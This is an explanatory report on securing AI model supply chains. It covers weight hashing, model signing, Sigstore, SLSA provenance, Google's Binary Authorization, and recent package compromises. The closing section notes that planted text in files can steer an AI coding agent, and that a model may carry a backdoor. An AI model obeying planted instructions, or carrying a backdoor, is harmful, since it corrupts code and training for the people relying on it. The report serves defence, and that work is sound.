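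One core needs 140 ÷ 1.4 = 100 seconds. Eight cores could finish in 12.5 seconds, but the disk needs 140 ÷ 3 ≈ 47 seconds to supply the data, so the check takes that long. A faster disk would shorten the check, but more cores would not.

The result depends heavily on the assumed hashing speed. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for an 8.6 GB model, depending on the hash function. At that rate, one core would need about seven minutes for the 140 GB model. Elsewhere in their paper, Spoczynski and Melara write that 100 GB can take "several minutes", which is slower than their estimate for 10,000 models implies.

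Any of these times is acceptable for a hospital that loads one model in the morning. They matter more to a company that starts new servers whenever demand rises, since each server must finish the check before it can answer anyone. Checking 10,000 models takes 50 to 100 hours if they are checked one after another, but a company with that many models can check them in parallel on its many machines.

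### Hashing on the GPU

Moving the check to the GPU can improve security as well as speed. Normally the main processor checks the file on disk, and the program then loads it into the GPU. An intruder on the machine can alter the model between these two steps, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. If the GPU hashes the weights after they arrive in its memory, the check covers the copy that will run.

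Sentry hashes model weights on NVIDIA GPUs. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them at the same time. It then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The fastest version reads the weights in place in memory and needed only 54 MB of extra space for the largest model tested. A simpler version first copied all the weights into one continuous region of memory, which doubled the memory required.

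Gan and Ghodsi found that the fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a conventional check on the main processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that the processor computed slowly. For SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to speed up, all the versions were between 1.1 and 30 times as fast as the conventional check. The conventional check also hashed each model sequentially, on a machine with 64 cores. Splitting the model into shards would have used more of those cores and narrowed the gap, perhaps by a lot.

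The largest model tested had 1.6 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger that run across many GPUs. Sentry checks only the weights that reach the GPU, so the hospital would still need an ordinary check for the tokenizer and template. Because a Merkle tree produces a different value from a plain hash of the file, Alder would have to sign the tree's value as well.

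Sentry can check training data too, which is harder because training programs shuffle examples from several sources together. It uses lattice hashing, which adds up the hashes of individual examples, so the total is the same in any order. The program keeps a running total for each source and compares it with the signed value once all the data has passed through. With small batches of images, checking took 13% of the time spent preparing data, compared with 41% when the main processor did the checking. However, the program detects tampering only at the end, after it has used the data.

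Spoczynski and Melara of Intel designed a similar system for much larger models. It also uses a Merkle tree, and it can process a model in pieces if the whole model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory. When someone fine-tunes part of a model, the system rehashes only the parts that changed. They want to run the system inside a protected area of the machine that even the machine's operator cannot alter, but extending that protection to the GPU depends on Intel hardware features that they describe as still to come.

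Spoczynski and Melara write that their approach cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and that it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. They base this mostly on hardware bandwidth, whereas Gan and Ghodsi timed particular models. By Spoczynski and Melara's own figures, the connection between the main computer and the GPU carries 32 GB per second, so moving 100 GB across it takes at least three seconds. The claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte can therefore hold only for data already in the GPU's memory.

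The sample code reads the model file once to hash it and then opens it again to load it, so an intruder could still swap in a tampered file between the two reads. A safer loader would read the file once, then hash and load the same bytes.

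## Whose signature it is: keys, identities and public logs

Anyone can sign a model, so an attacker who alters Alder's tokenizer can sign a new manifest with their own key. The check will pass unless the hospital's staff have decided beforehand whose signature to accept.

They also need a safe way to learn which key or identity is Alder's. NVIDIA tells customers to download its public certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and a first-time customer would not notice. The hospital would do better to fetch the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through another channel, and then keep using its own copy.

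### Long-lived keys and company certificates

OMS lets the publisher choose how to sign, and Red Hat lists four options. The simplest is a raw key. Alder generates a key pair, publishes the public key and keeps the private key for years. A raw public key contains no name or expiry date, so the hospital must keep its own record that the key is Alder's. A self-signed certificate adds a name and dates, but anyone can write "Alder" in a certificate they sign themselves. Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

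For a company certificate, a certificate authority checks Alder's identity and then signs a certificate that ties Alder's name to its key. The authority may serve the public or belong to Alder's own company. If the hospital trusts the authority, Alder can replace its key without contacting every user. The remaining option, keyless signing through Sigstore, works differently and is explained below.

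Raw keys and company certificates both depend on a private key that must stay secret for years. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, describes how this usually goes wrong. An organisation keeps its only key online so that a server can sign releases automatically, and anyone who breaks into the server can then sign whatever they like. A hardware device that never reveals the key prevents an intruder from copying it, but they can still request signatures while they have access.

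The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for software registries, limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing authority among several keys. The root keys stay offline and determine which other keys are valid. A second key signs the list of files and their hashes, and a third signs a record of that list's current version. Only the fourth key has to be online, and it is used only to confirm that this version is still current. A thief who steals it cannot add a file or change a hash. Because version numbers only go up, TUF also stops an attacker from passing off an old release as the latest one, which a signature on a single model cannot do.

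### A keyless signature, step by step

Keyless signing does use a key, but the signer throws it away within minutes. The hospital relies on a login identity instead, such as an email address at Alder. An engineer at Alder signs a model as follows:

1. **Login.** The signing program sends the engineer to an identity provider, such as GitHub or Alder's own login service. After the login, the provider issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the user as release@alder.example. The protocol is OpenID Connect, which many websites use for their "sign in with" buttons.
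2. **Certificate.** The program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the email address for about ten minutes.
3. **Signature.** The program signs the statement that contains the manifest and discards the private key.
4. **Log entry.** The program sends a hash of the statement, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. This is a public record to which Sigstore can add entries but from which it should never remove any. Rekor returns the time and a proof that the entry is in the log, and the program saves both in the signature file.
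5. **Later check.** Months later, the hospital runs the check and states the identity and login provider it expects. The program confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the identity and provider match, and that the signature fits the key. It also confirms that the log entry is genuine and that the signing took place within the ten minutes. It then compares the files with the manifest.

The certificate expired long before the hospital's check, so the check depends on reliable evidence of when Alder signed. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that the evidence can come from the log or from a separate timestamp service.

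The hospital can check the proof without a copy of the log because the log is a Merkle tree, like the one Sentry builds from a model's weights. Suppose the log has four entries and Alder's is the third. Rekor combines the first two hashes into one value and the last two into another, then combines those into a top value, which it signs. The proof for Alder's entry is the hash of the fourth entry and the combined value for the first two. With these, the hospital can compute the top value and compare it with the one Rekor signed. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte at 32 bytes each.

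A flaw that Chainguard, a software security company, found in November 2026 shows how much Sigstore depends on the time evidence. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for Ed25519, one of the signature algorithms it supports. With that key, one fixed 64-byte signature was valid for every message. An attacker with one stolen login token could obtain a certificate for the key and a timestamp for the signature, then attach both to new files indefinitely. The timestamp remained valid because the signature never changed. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for its Go, Rust and Python software the same day. The model-signing tool builds on the Python library, so the hospital should make sure its copy of the library is up to date.

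### What theft allows and how trust ends

An attacker who wants to sign as Alder needs different secrets under each method, and Alder has different ways to respond.

| | Raw key | Company certificate | Keyless signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital records | Alder's public key | The authority it trusts and Alder's name | Alder's login identity and provider |
| What the attacker steals | The private key | The private key | A login or token for that identity |
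| How long the theft is useful | Until every user stops accepting the key | Until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it | Until Alder regains control of the account |
| How Alder can notice | Someone finds a forged model | Someone finds a forged model | An unexpected entry appears in the log |
| How the hospital withdraws trust | It deletes the key | It checks the authority's list of revoked certificates | It refuses the identity, or signatures from certain dates |

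The log can help Alder detect misuse but does not prevent it. A thief who logs in as Alder gets a genuine certificate and log entry, and the hospital's check passes. The entry is public, however, so Alder can discover the misuse by watching for entries under its own identities and comparing them with its list of releases. If nobody at Alder looks, the forged signature can go unnoticed for months.

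Recorded times also make it easier to withdraw trust. Suppose a thief could sign as Alder from 3 to 5 March. With keyless signatures, the hospital can reject everything signed as Alder on those days and keep the rest. A signature from a raw key carries no independent evidence of its date, so the thief can backdate it to January. Once Alder learns that its key was stolen, it has to retire the key and sign all its good models again.

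If only one model is bad, withdrawing trust in the signer is excessive. But the signature on that model remains valid because the files have not changed, so the hospital needs its own list of root hashes to refuse, whichever method Alder uses.

Keyless signing mostly moves the risk from key storage to accounts. Alder can sign from a workflow, an automated build process that also serves as the signing identity. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, uses the same kind of identity for uploads, and its *Security model* warns that a weak workflow can be equivalent to a stolen credential. On GitHub, any workflow in a repository can request a token if it has the right permission. An insider at Alder who can add a workflow might therefore be able to sign a model without knowing anyone's password. This becomes harder if the hospital accepts signatures from only one named workflow.

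The public log is also awkward for a laboratory that wants to sign unreleased models, because it records who signed and when. Alder could run a private Sigstore service instead, and the model-signing tool's PyPI page describes a setting for this. But outsiders could then not check the log for misuse unless Alder gave them access.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has the largest signing programme among the companies that describe their practice in detail. It has used a company certificate to sign the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signing. Signed models carry a badge on the website, and a command-line tool lists which models have a signed version.

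NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it rather than straight after training, so someone could tamper with the model in between. NVIDIA's catalogue also includes other developers' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but a customer would need evidence from Meta to check that the files match Meta's release.

IBM signs Granite models with the keyless method. Its command for checking the signer's identity specifies the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service as the provider. If someone altered a Granite model and signed it through a personal GitHub account, Fulcio would issue a genuine certificate and Rekor would add a genuine entry, but the check would fail because neither the address nor the provider would match. The provider matters because another login service might be less careful about who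 can register an IBM address.

IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns that it may make incompatible changes. Its page writes the address in lower case in the text but with capitals in the command. A program that compares the two exactly would treat them as different identities, so it is safer to copy the command.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload a model as usual to Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, and the hub signs it in the background. The hub acts as the login provider, obtains a short-lived certificate in the uploader's name and records the signature in Sigstore's log. The hub would sign an impostor's uploads too, so it must confirm that an account belongs to Meta before users can rely on OpenSSF's claim that they no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. An intruder who controlled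 the hub's login system could also sign as any of its users, though each signature would appear in the log.

Hugging Face also supports an older kind of signature. Its repositories use Git, and authors can sign their commits (recorded changes) with the program GPG. According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024), the site checks each signature against the GPG key in the author's profile and shows a "Verified" badge if it is valid. The badge protects against someone who uses the author's name in a commit but cannot change the author's profile. Someone who takes over the account may be able to add a new key and get the badge by signing with it.

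Users also had trouble checking these signatures independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' GPG keys, and few were available elsewhere. The researchers had to rely on the site's own badge to judge whether signatures were valid. Any publisher can avoid this by including an OMS signature among the model's files, since the hub does not need to do anything special with it.

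In June 2026, Hugging Face began letting automated workflows publish models under their own identities, without a stored password (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). This makes upload rights harder to steal, but it does not sign the model. The same identities could support keyless signing like that in the Kaggle prototype. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, which gives the company an owner with experience of signing.

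Nobody appears to have published a count of OMS-signed models on public hubs. The closest figure is an old one for signed commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found them in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%), and only two verified organisations had any signed commits. Arif and colleagues wrote in 2026 that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release, including its templates and settings, but they did not count how many do.

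Commit signing is more common in software generally. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.9 billion commits, although a share of commits is not directly comparable with a share of repositories. Almost 99% of the signed commits used PGP, the standard behind GPG, and only 0.02% used certificates of the kind that Sigstore issues for keyless signing.

Signatures also offer no protection until someone checks them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), organisations still have to set up this check by hand when they download a model to a server. Red Hat ships a tool that automates the check for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. The tool adds a signature check before a program starts, but only if an administrator has labelled that program for checking. If the administrator forgets the label,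 the tool skips the check, so the hospital should also have a rule that stops unlabelled programs from loading models.

### Signed malware is still malware

The main objection to signing is that a bad model can have a valid signature. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders tampered with the software before the company signed it, so customers who checked the signature correctly found that the update came from SolarWinds. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, writes that the backdoored files went unnoticed for months partly because their signature was valid.

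The same could happen with a model if an intruder reached Alder's training machines. A dishonest publisher does not need to break in. Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that someone who converts a model to a smaller format can add a backdoor and validly sign the result.

Supporters reply that signatures are useful mainly after something has gone wrong. Nesbitt imagines a user who already records each package's hash and asks what a signature would add. The hash shows that the files haven't changed since the user first recorded it, but they may have been the wrong files from the start. If an attacker has swapped the files on a mirror site, a signature check lets the user refuse them at the first download.

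This does not protect against attacks like SolarWinds, where the signer's own systems were compromised. For such cases, Nesbitt suggests having two independent parties build the same software and compare the results. This is a good defence for ordinary programs but rarely works for trained models.

The argument about recall is more convincing. Suppose Alder discovers in June that an intruder had access to its training machines in April. Alder can publish the root hashes of the affected models, and the hospital can search its systems for them, even if someone has renamed the files. This search requires only the hashes, but signatures add a reliable way to find everything else Alder approved during those weeks and prevent Alder from denying that it released the models.

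Accountability depends on who signs. A company with customers and a reputation risks losing both if it signs a harmful model, whereas an anonymous uploader can sign with a throwaway email account and abandon it. The hospital should therefore trust a file signed by a stranger no more than an unsigned one. Pearcy recommends scanning models for malicious content as well as signing them. His company, HiddenLayer, sells a scanner, but the advice is sound because a scan can find problems that were present before the model was signed.

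### Whether the algorithms will hold

All of these methods assume that nobody can work out a private key from its public key. By default, Sigstore uses the ECDSA algorithm with the elliptic curve P-256 and the hash function SHA-256, according to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). The example in PyPI's instructions for signing models with a raw key also uses P-256. Sigstore's software now supports other choices, including larger curves and RSA, an older algorithm that does not use curves.

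On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

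Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected algorithms or disclosed whether the flaws break them or only weaken them. Nobody can therefore tell from the announcement whether model signatures are affected.

Specialists have tried to infer more from an advisory the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued three days earlier. Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that P-256 and similar curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told organisations to check for algorithms outside its approved lists, which exclude P-256, and accepted RSA and the larger curve P-384 as temporary choices. If Valsorda is right, the default algorithm for keyless model signing is at risk.

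Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubts this reading because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the advisory would have listed them whether or not someone had found a new attack. This is a strong objection to treating the list as evidence about P-256, but it does not show that P-256 is safe. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, says that Cloudflare received a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him as warning more broadly that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

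If an attacker could break P-256, the short life of a keyless signing key would give little protection, because Fulcio and Rekor have their own keys that last much longer. An attacker who worked out Fulcio's private key could issue certificates in Alder's name without stealing a login. With Rekor's key as well, they could forge the proof of a log entry, so the hospital's check would pass and nothing would appear in the public log for Alder to notice.

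Support for post-quantum signatures is still partial. Sigstore (2025) planned to let people experiment with ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum algorithms, in their own signing software. Its public service would wait for a well-tested version in the Go programming language's standard library. Trail of Bits has since written code for ML-DSA and another post-quantum algorithm, LMS. In May 2026, Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, demonstrated three ways to protect the service and listed the choice between them as an open question:

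- **A second signature on the log.** Rekor would sign its records with both ECDSA and ML-DSA. An attacker could still forge a certificate, but would have to enter it in the real log, where Alder could see it.
- **A second signature in each certificate.** Fulcio would add an ML-DSA signature that older software could ignore. Certificates would grow from about 750 bytes to 7.9 KB.
- **One signature for a batch of certificates.** This adds much less data per certificate, but signers have to wait for a batch to fill and every user needs new software.

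The extra size matters mainly to whoever runs the log, which stores an entry for every signature. The largest of Conner's signature files is 43.6 KB, compared with about 6.5 KB today, but this adds little to the download when the model itself may be many gigabytes.

Alder can add a post-quantum signature to an existing model without changing the model, because OMS keeps signatures in separate files. Getting users to stop accepting the old signatures is harder. Hurst makes the same point about certificate authorities, noting that if attackers can forge certificates under an old authority, everyone who still trusts it is exposed, even if they already trust its replacement. Similarly, Alder's new signature would not protect the hospital if the hospital's software still accepted a P-256 signature alone.

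Until the companies or the government disclose more, the hospital can rely less on signatures for the models it already has. If it checked Alder's model last year and stored the root hash where an intruder cannot change it, staff can compare the files with that hash at any time. A newly forged signature would not affect the result, provided the hash function remains secure.

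## Protecting training code and recording how a model was made

The hospital can detect a changed file by comparing its hash with an earlier one. This doesn't work if someone changes the training code before Alder trains a model, because no hash of a clean model exists. Suppose an intruder adds a line of code that changes the dose wherever a certain drug appears in the text fed to the model. Alder trains the model, then hashes and signs the weights. The signature is valid and later hash comparisons match, because the weights were already corrupted when Alder hashed them. Altering the dataset or a Python package that the code uses would have the same effect.

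Alder therefore needs controls that work before and during training. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat training as a kind of build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. The inputs are code, datasets and a training framework, and the output is a model. On this view, Alder can borrow most of its controls from ordinary software development, where companies have used them for years.

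### Review by a second person

A branch is one sequence of changes in a repository, and Alder trains its release models only with code from the branch called main. If Alder protects main, the hosting service blocks direct changes to it. An engineer has to make each change on a separate branch and propose it. The service then shows the old and new code together, and a colleague must approve the change before it enters main.

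Version 1.2 of SLSA, announced in November 2025, added a Source Track with detailed rules for protecting source code (SLSA, 2025). Approval has to cover the final version of a change, since an engineer could otherwise get approval for a harmless change and then add another line. Approval for one branch does not carry over to another. Nobody may overwrite a branch's history, because an intruder could then remove a malicious line after the training run and leave no trace.

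| Source level | What the organisation does | What Alder gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps its code in version control | Each training run can name an exact version of the code |
| 2 | Preserves the full history and a tamper-resistant record of each change | Alder can find out who changed a line, and when |
| 3 | Enforces its own chosen rules on protected branches without a break | A rule such as "tests must pass" has held since a known date |
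| 4 | Has two trusted people agree to every change | One person alone cannot alter the code |

Alder could reach level 3 without any review, because SLSA requires a second person only at level 4. The specification also lists the values that a hosting service may use in the summary it issues, but the list stops at level 3, so a service that follows it exactly cannot report level 4. This is probably an oversight.

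Review also works only on material that people can read. SLSA defines source as something people wrote or reviewed directly, so its finished source levels don't cover the largest input to a language model, a dataset collected from millions of web pages. Such a dataset fits better under SLSA's definition of a dependency, but the Dependency Track is still in development.

### Pinned packages

Alder's own code is a small part of what runs during training. It imports Python packages, which import other packages. By default, an installer fetches the newest suitable version of each, so the same training code can run different software from one day to the next. Engineers prevent this by pinning, which means listing the exact version of every package in a lock file, preferably with its hash. The list must include the packages that other packages import.

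The PyTorch attack that Google cites in SAIF shows why the hash matters. The attacker imitated torchtriton, a package that PyTorch supplied from its own index, and pip installed the attacker's copy from PyPI instead, as Sophos explains. According to PyTorch, anyone who used pip to install a nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 received a malicious program. Users of the stable version did not. If a lock file had held the hash of the genuine torchtriton, pip would have rejected the attacker's copy.

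### Isolated builds

Reviewed code and pinned packages can still produce a bad result if someone interferes with the machine that combines them. SLSA's Build Track grades the protection against this. At level 1, the build produces a provenance record, possibly unsigned, which mainly catches mistakes such as building from the wrong version. At level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record itself. An employee may still be able to forge a record easily, but would have to attack the service deliberately and risk dismissal. At level 3, the service also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing key away from user-defined build steps.

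Separating the key matters because packages can run code during those steps. A malicious package that could read the key could alter the program and then sign a record that hides the change. However, SLSA grades each artifact separately from its dependencies, so Alder's training software could reach level 3 and still import a package that has reached no level.

### Attacks on LiteLLM and Agent Framework

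LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call more than 100 language-model services in the same way. Its server version stores the keys to those services, which makes it a valuable target, and attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, report that the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's security team traced the attack to an upload token stolen through Trivy, a security scanner, according to a Korean account, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). BoostSecurity, in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, could not establish which machine had run a poisoned copy of the scanner. LiteLLM's maintainers could have blocked this route by pinning the scanner to a known hash, or by keeping the upload token where the scanner could not read it.

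LiteLLM then introduced a new release pipeline, which its *Security Update* (2026) says has isolated environments and stronger security checks. LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone had put in a public repository in May. Staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker used the key to get into an internal tool for running AI agents, and from there obtained three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to push the malicious release and to approve it.

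The pipeline correctly built and signed the code it received, so a provenance record would have listed the right repository and build service. A rule requiring a second approval does little against someone who can act as both author and approver. Revoking the key in May would have stopped this attack. Alder could also require each approver to touch a physical security key, which an intruder with a stolen token cannot do.

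Martin reports that the security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000, and that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload. On PyPI, only people who installed LiteLLM between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC without specifying a fixed version were exposed. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Contained* that customers on the private enterprise release were unaffected.

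In November 2026, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official package for building AI agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes malware that ran every time Python started. It looked for secrets belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds. An attacker who steals build secrets may be able to tamper with the victim's next release.

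| Attack | Time available | Reach | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Five days | Linux users of PyTorch's nightly versions | A lock file with hashes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Anyone who installed either version | A pinned scanner, or an upload token out of its reach |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About two hours on PyPI | About 49,000 downloads | Revoking the exposed key; for users, a pinned version |
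| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Two releases 33 minutes apart | Anyone who installed either version | For users, a pinned version |

The 2026 malware targeted login credentials rather than models. But a malicious package runs with the same permissions as the training code that imports it, so it could alter the training data or the model's weights just as easily.

Pinning protects Alder only until it updates the list, because a new version may be malicious. A rule against adopting any version less than a week old would have avoided the torchtriton attack and both LiteLLM attacks. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so Alder would need a way to make exceptions.

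### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google combines most of these controls in one check. Borg is the system that runs programs on Google's computers, and it starts more than 4 billion containers a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) decides which programs may run there. Google describes the process as follows:

1. An engineer proposes a change, and at least one other engineer approves it.
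2. A locked-down build service turns the approved code into a program. It signs a record of the sources, the dependencies, the build settings and the hash of the result.
3. Someone asks Borg to run the program under a service identity, an account for software that determines which data it may read.
4. Borg asks BAB whether the program meets the policy for that identity. By default, the code must come from a specified place in Google's repository, and the settings for the run must have passed the same review as code.
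5. If the program passes, Borg gives it the certificate it needs to identify itself to other services. Otherwise the program does not start.

The rule about settings is especially useful for training, because the dataset's location is often a setting. Without the rule, an insider who could not change the code could still point an approved program at poisoned data. The check applies even to employees with permission to run the service, and BAB rechecks running programs at least once a day.

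In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by giving a reason. An insider could misuse this override, but BAB logs the code and alerts both the security team and the team that owns the service. Outside code is a weaker point because Google checks that an imported change is appropriate but often lacks the same review controls for each change that outside developers make.

The most important exception is machine learning. In a text last updated in May 2024, Google says iterative development of machine-learning code is a poor fit for human review before deployment. It uses "alternative controls" instead, but does not describe them. The exception is understandable for experiments, since researchers may try dozens of small changes in a day. Alder could let them experiment freely and still require reviewed code for any run that produces a model for release.

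Lees and Chuvakin advise newcomers to start by logging what the check would have blocked. The next step is to require a signature from the build service. After that, an organisation can add further conditions.

### A provenance record for a training run

If Alder trains on a service of this kind, the service can write a record when the run ends. The invented example below follows SLSA's build model, in which the platform records the outputs, settings and dependencies. The service would sign the record as an attestation in the in-toto format, which OMS also uses.

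| Item | Entry | How the service knows |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Model with root hash 41d7 | It hashed the finished files |
| Code | Version 3fa9 of the training repository, branch main | It fetched this version itself |
| Settings | Configuration file with hash c210 | It read the file at the start |
| Packages | Lock file with hash 88d0 | It installed the packages from this list |
| Medical texts | Version 4, hash 6e12 | It hashed the texts as it read them |
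| Web text | A storage address | An engineer supplied the address |
| Time | 3 to 24 May 2026, with two restarts | It used its own clock and log |

A valid signature proves that the training service issued this record of the run. If the service records runs accurately and is well isolated, the hospital can rule out several attacks. If someone swaps the weights after training, the new root hash won't match any record. An engineer who trains from a private branch can't get a record that names main. The hospital has to decide beforehand which service, repository and branch it will accept, because a genuine record of the wrong process also has a valid signature.

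The hospital must still trust the administrators of the service, who might be able to make it sign a false record. The entry for the code identifies version 3fa9 but does not show that it is harmless. The hash of the medical texts would reveal a later change, but not a false document that was there from the start. The web text has the weakest entry, since someone could replace the files at that address without affecting the record. Unless the service blocks or logs every other source of data, the training run may have used data that the record omits.

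### Why training is harder to cover than a software build

A typical software build takes minutes and needs no human intervention, whereas a large training run takes weeks. The record must include each restart, new setting or addition of data during that time, or it won't accurately describe how the model was made. The service that writes the record must also be outside the control of whoever starts the run. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that AI developers need special reusable training services that support GPUs and similar chips that ordinary builds seldom require.

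A second party usually can't check the record by repeating the training run either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Thousands of GPU cores working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. The differences are tiny, but changing even one bit of the model changes its hash.

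Training programs also save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which they can resume after a failure. An intruder who can write to that storage could alter the latest checkpoint, crash the run and wait for it to restart. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint of a long run on shared machines, but their signing library leaves this off by default because of the delay it adds.

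A rough calculation suggests the delay is bearable. If Alder saves the 140 GB model from the earlier example every hour for three weeks, and each save takes 47 seconds to hash, hashing all 504 checkpoints takes about 6.6 hours, or 1.3% of the run. Real checkpoints are often several times larger because they hold more than the weights, but the program can hash one while training continues.

Datasets raise the question of how much detail to record. A name or address takes almost no space and proves little. A hash for every example would let Alder show that a particular document was in the training data, but it takes more storage and effort. Chaudhuri and colleagues were still weighing the options between these extremes in April 2024. They describe three ways to collect the information:

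- The libraries that load data and save models can log what they read and write. This misses any program that bypasses them.
- Engineers can extract the information from storage logs, which cover every file access. Matching low-level entries to particular datasets and models is often difficult.
- The training job can declare its inputs and outputs in advance and run in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks everything else. This gives the best record, but the whole organisation has to work this way.

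Google was exploring using its existing storage logs, because fully isolating training seemed difficult and costly. It was also starting to sign records that tie each model to the service account used to train it. Anyone who checked a model's record would then detect if an insider had overwritten the weights.

### A proposed standard for the whole lifecycle

The most ambitious current proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), covers everything from the training data to each answer a model gives. Sharif submitted it on 31 March 2026 as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals can submit such drafts, and submission does not imply the IETF's approval. Sharif intended it to become a standard, but drafts last at most six months, and this version expired on 2 October 2026.

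Sharif proposes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and each answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the data. The developer hashes each training document and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, which would let them prove that a document was in the collection without revealing the others. For the 15 million documents in the sample record, each proof would take about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

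The design is more complete for data than for code. The sample record for the weights links to the data and names a training run, but it has no entry for the version of the training code or for the packages. An auditor could follow the whole chain without learning that someone had altered the data-loading program. The draft handles quantization better because that record includes a hash of the conversion tool.

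The record also relies on the developer to state truthfully which data produced the weights. Anyone who holds the signing key can put the hash of a clean dataset into the record for a model trained on something else. The sample entry for poison screening, which reports that no documents were flagged, could be falsified in the same way. An isolated training service could make these statements more credible, but Sharif does not require one. The draft specifies P-256 for all signatures, so it would need a new algorithm if current doubts about that curve prove justified.

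### The insider who may change the code

An engineer on Alder's training team needs permission to change the training code, so access rules cannot stop that engineer from tampering with it. SLSA cites SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange where a contractor with legitimate access added code that redirected funds to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught the malicious change.

Sabotage of a model can be much harder to spot than a diverted payment. For example, an engineer could change a filter to remove documents with too many capital letters, which include most official warnings about one drug. A reviewer might mistake this for sensible data cleaning. With review in place, the engineer must still deceive or recruit a colleague, and the change history records both names. Review doesn't protect against a harmful change that Alder's management wants, and SLSA explicitly excludes malicious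 producers from its scope.

AI systems now write much of the code that people review, and most of it at the leading AI companies. SLSA still requires each reviewer to be a "trusted person", who must be human. If an engineer submits code that an AI wrote and a colleague approves it, the change meets level 4, even if neither read it closely. If an AI agent submits the change under its own account, two people must approve it. A second AI system can help look for faults, but its approval does not count.

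An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from review, as some do for programs that update package versions. SLSA requires that no one person can influence such a robot's identity or code. An AI coding agent is a poor fit for this exemption because one engineer's instructions, or text an outsider has planted in a file it reads, can change what it writes.

If AI produces more code than people can read carefully, Alder has to choose which code they review. The best candidates are the parts that load data, save checkpoints, install packages and handle keys, and the rules for code review. Alder should also record which AI model wrote each change, so that if a model later turns out to have a backdoor, staff can find the code it wrote and the training runs that used that code.

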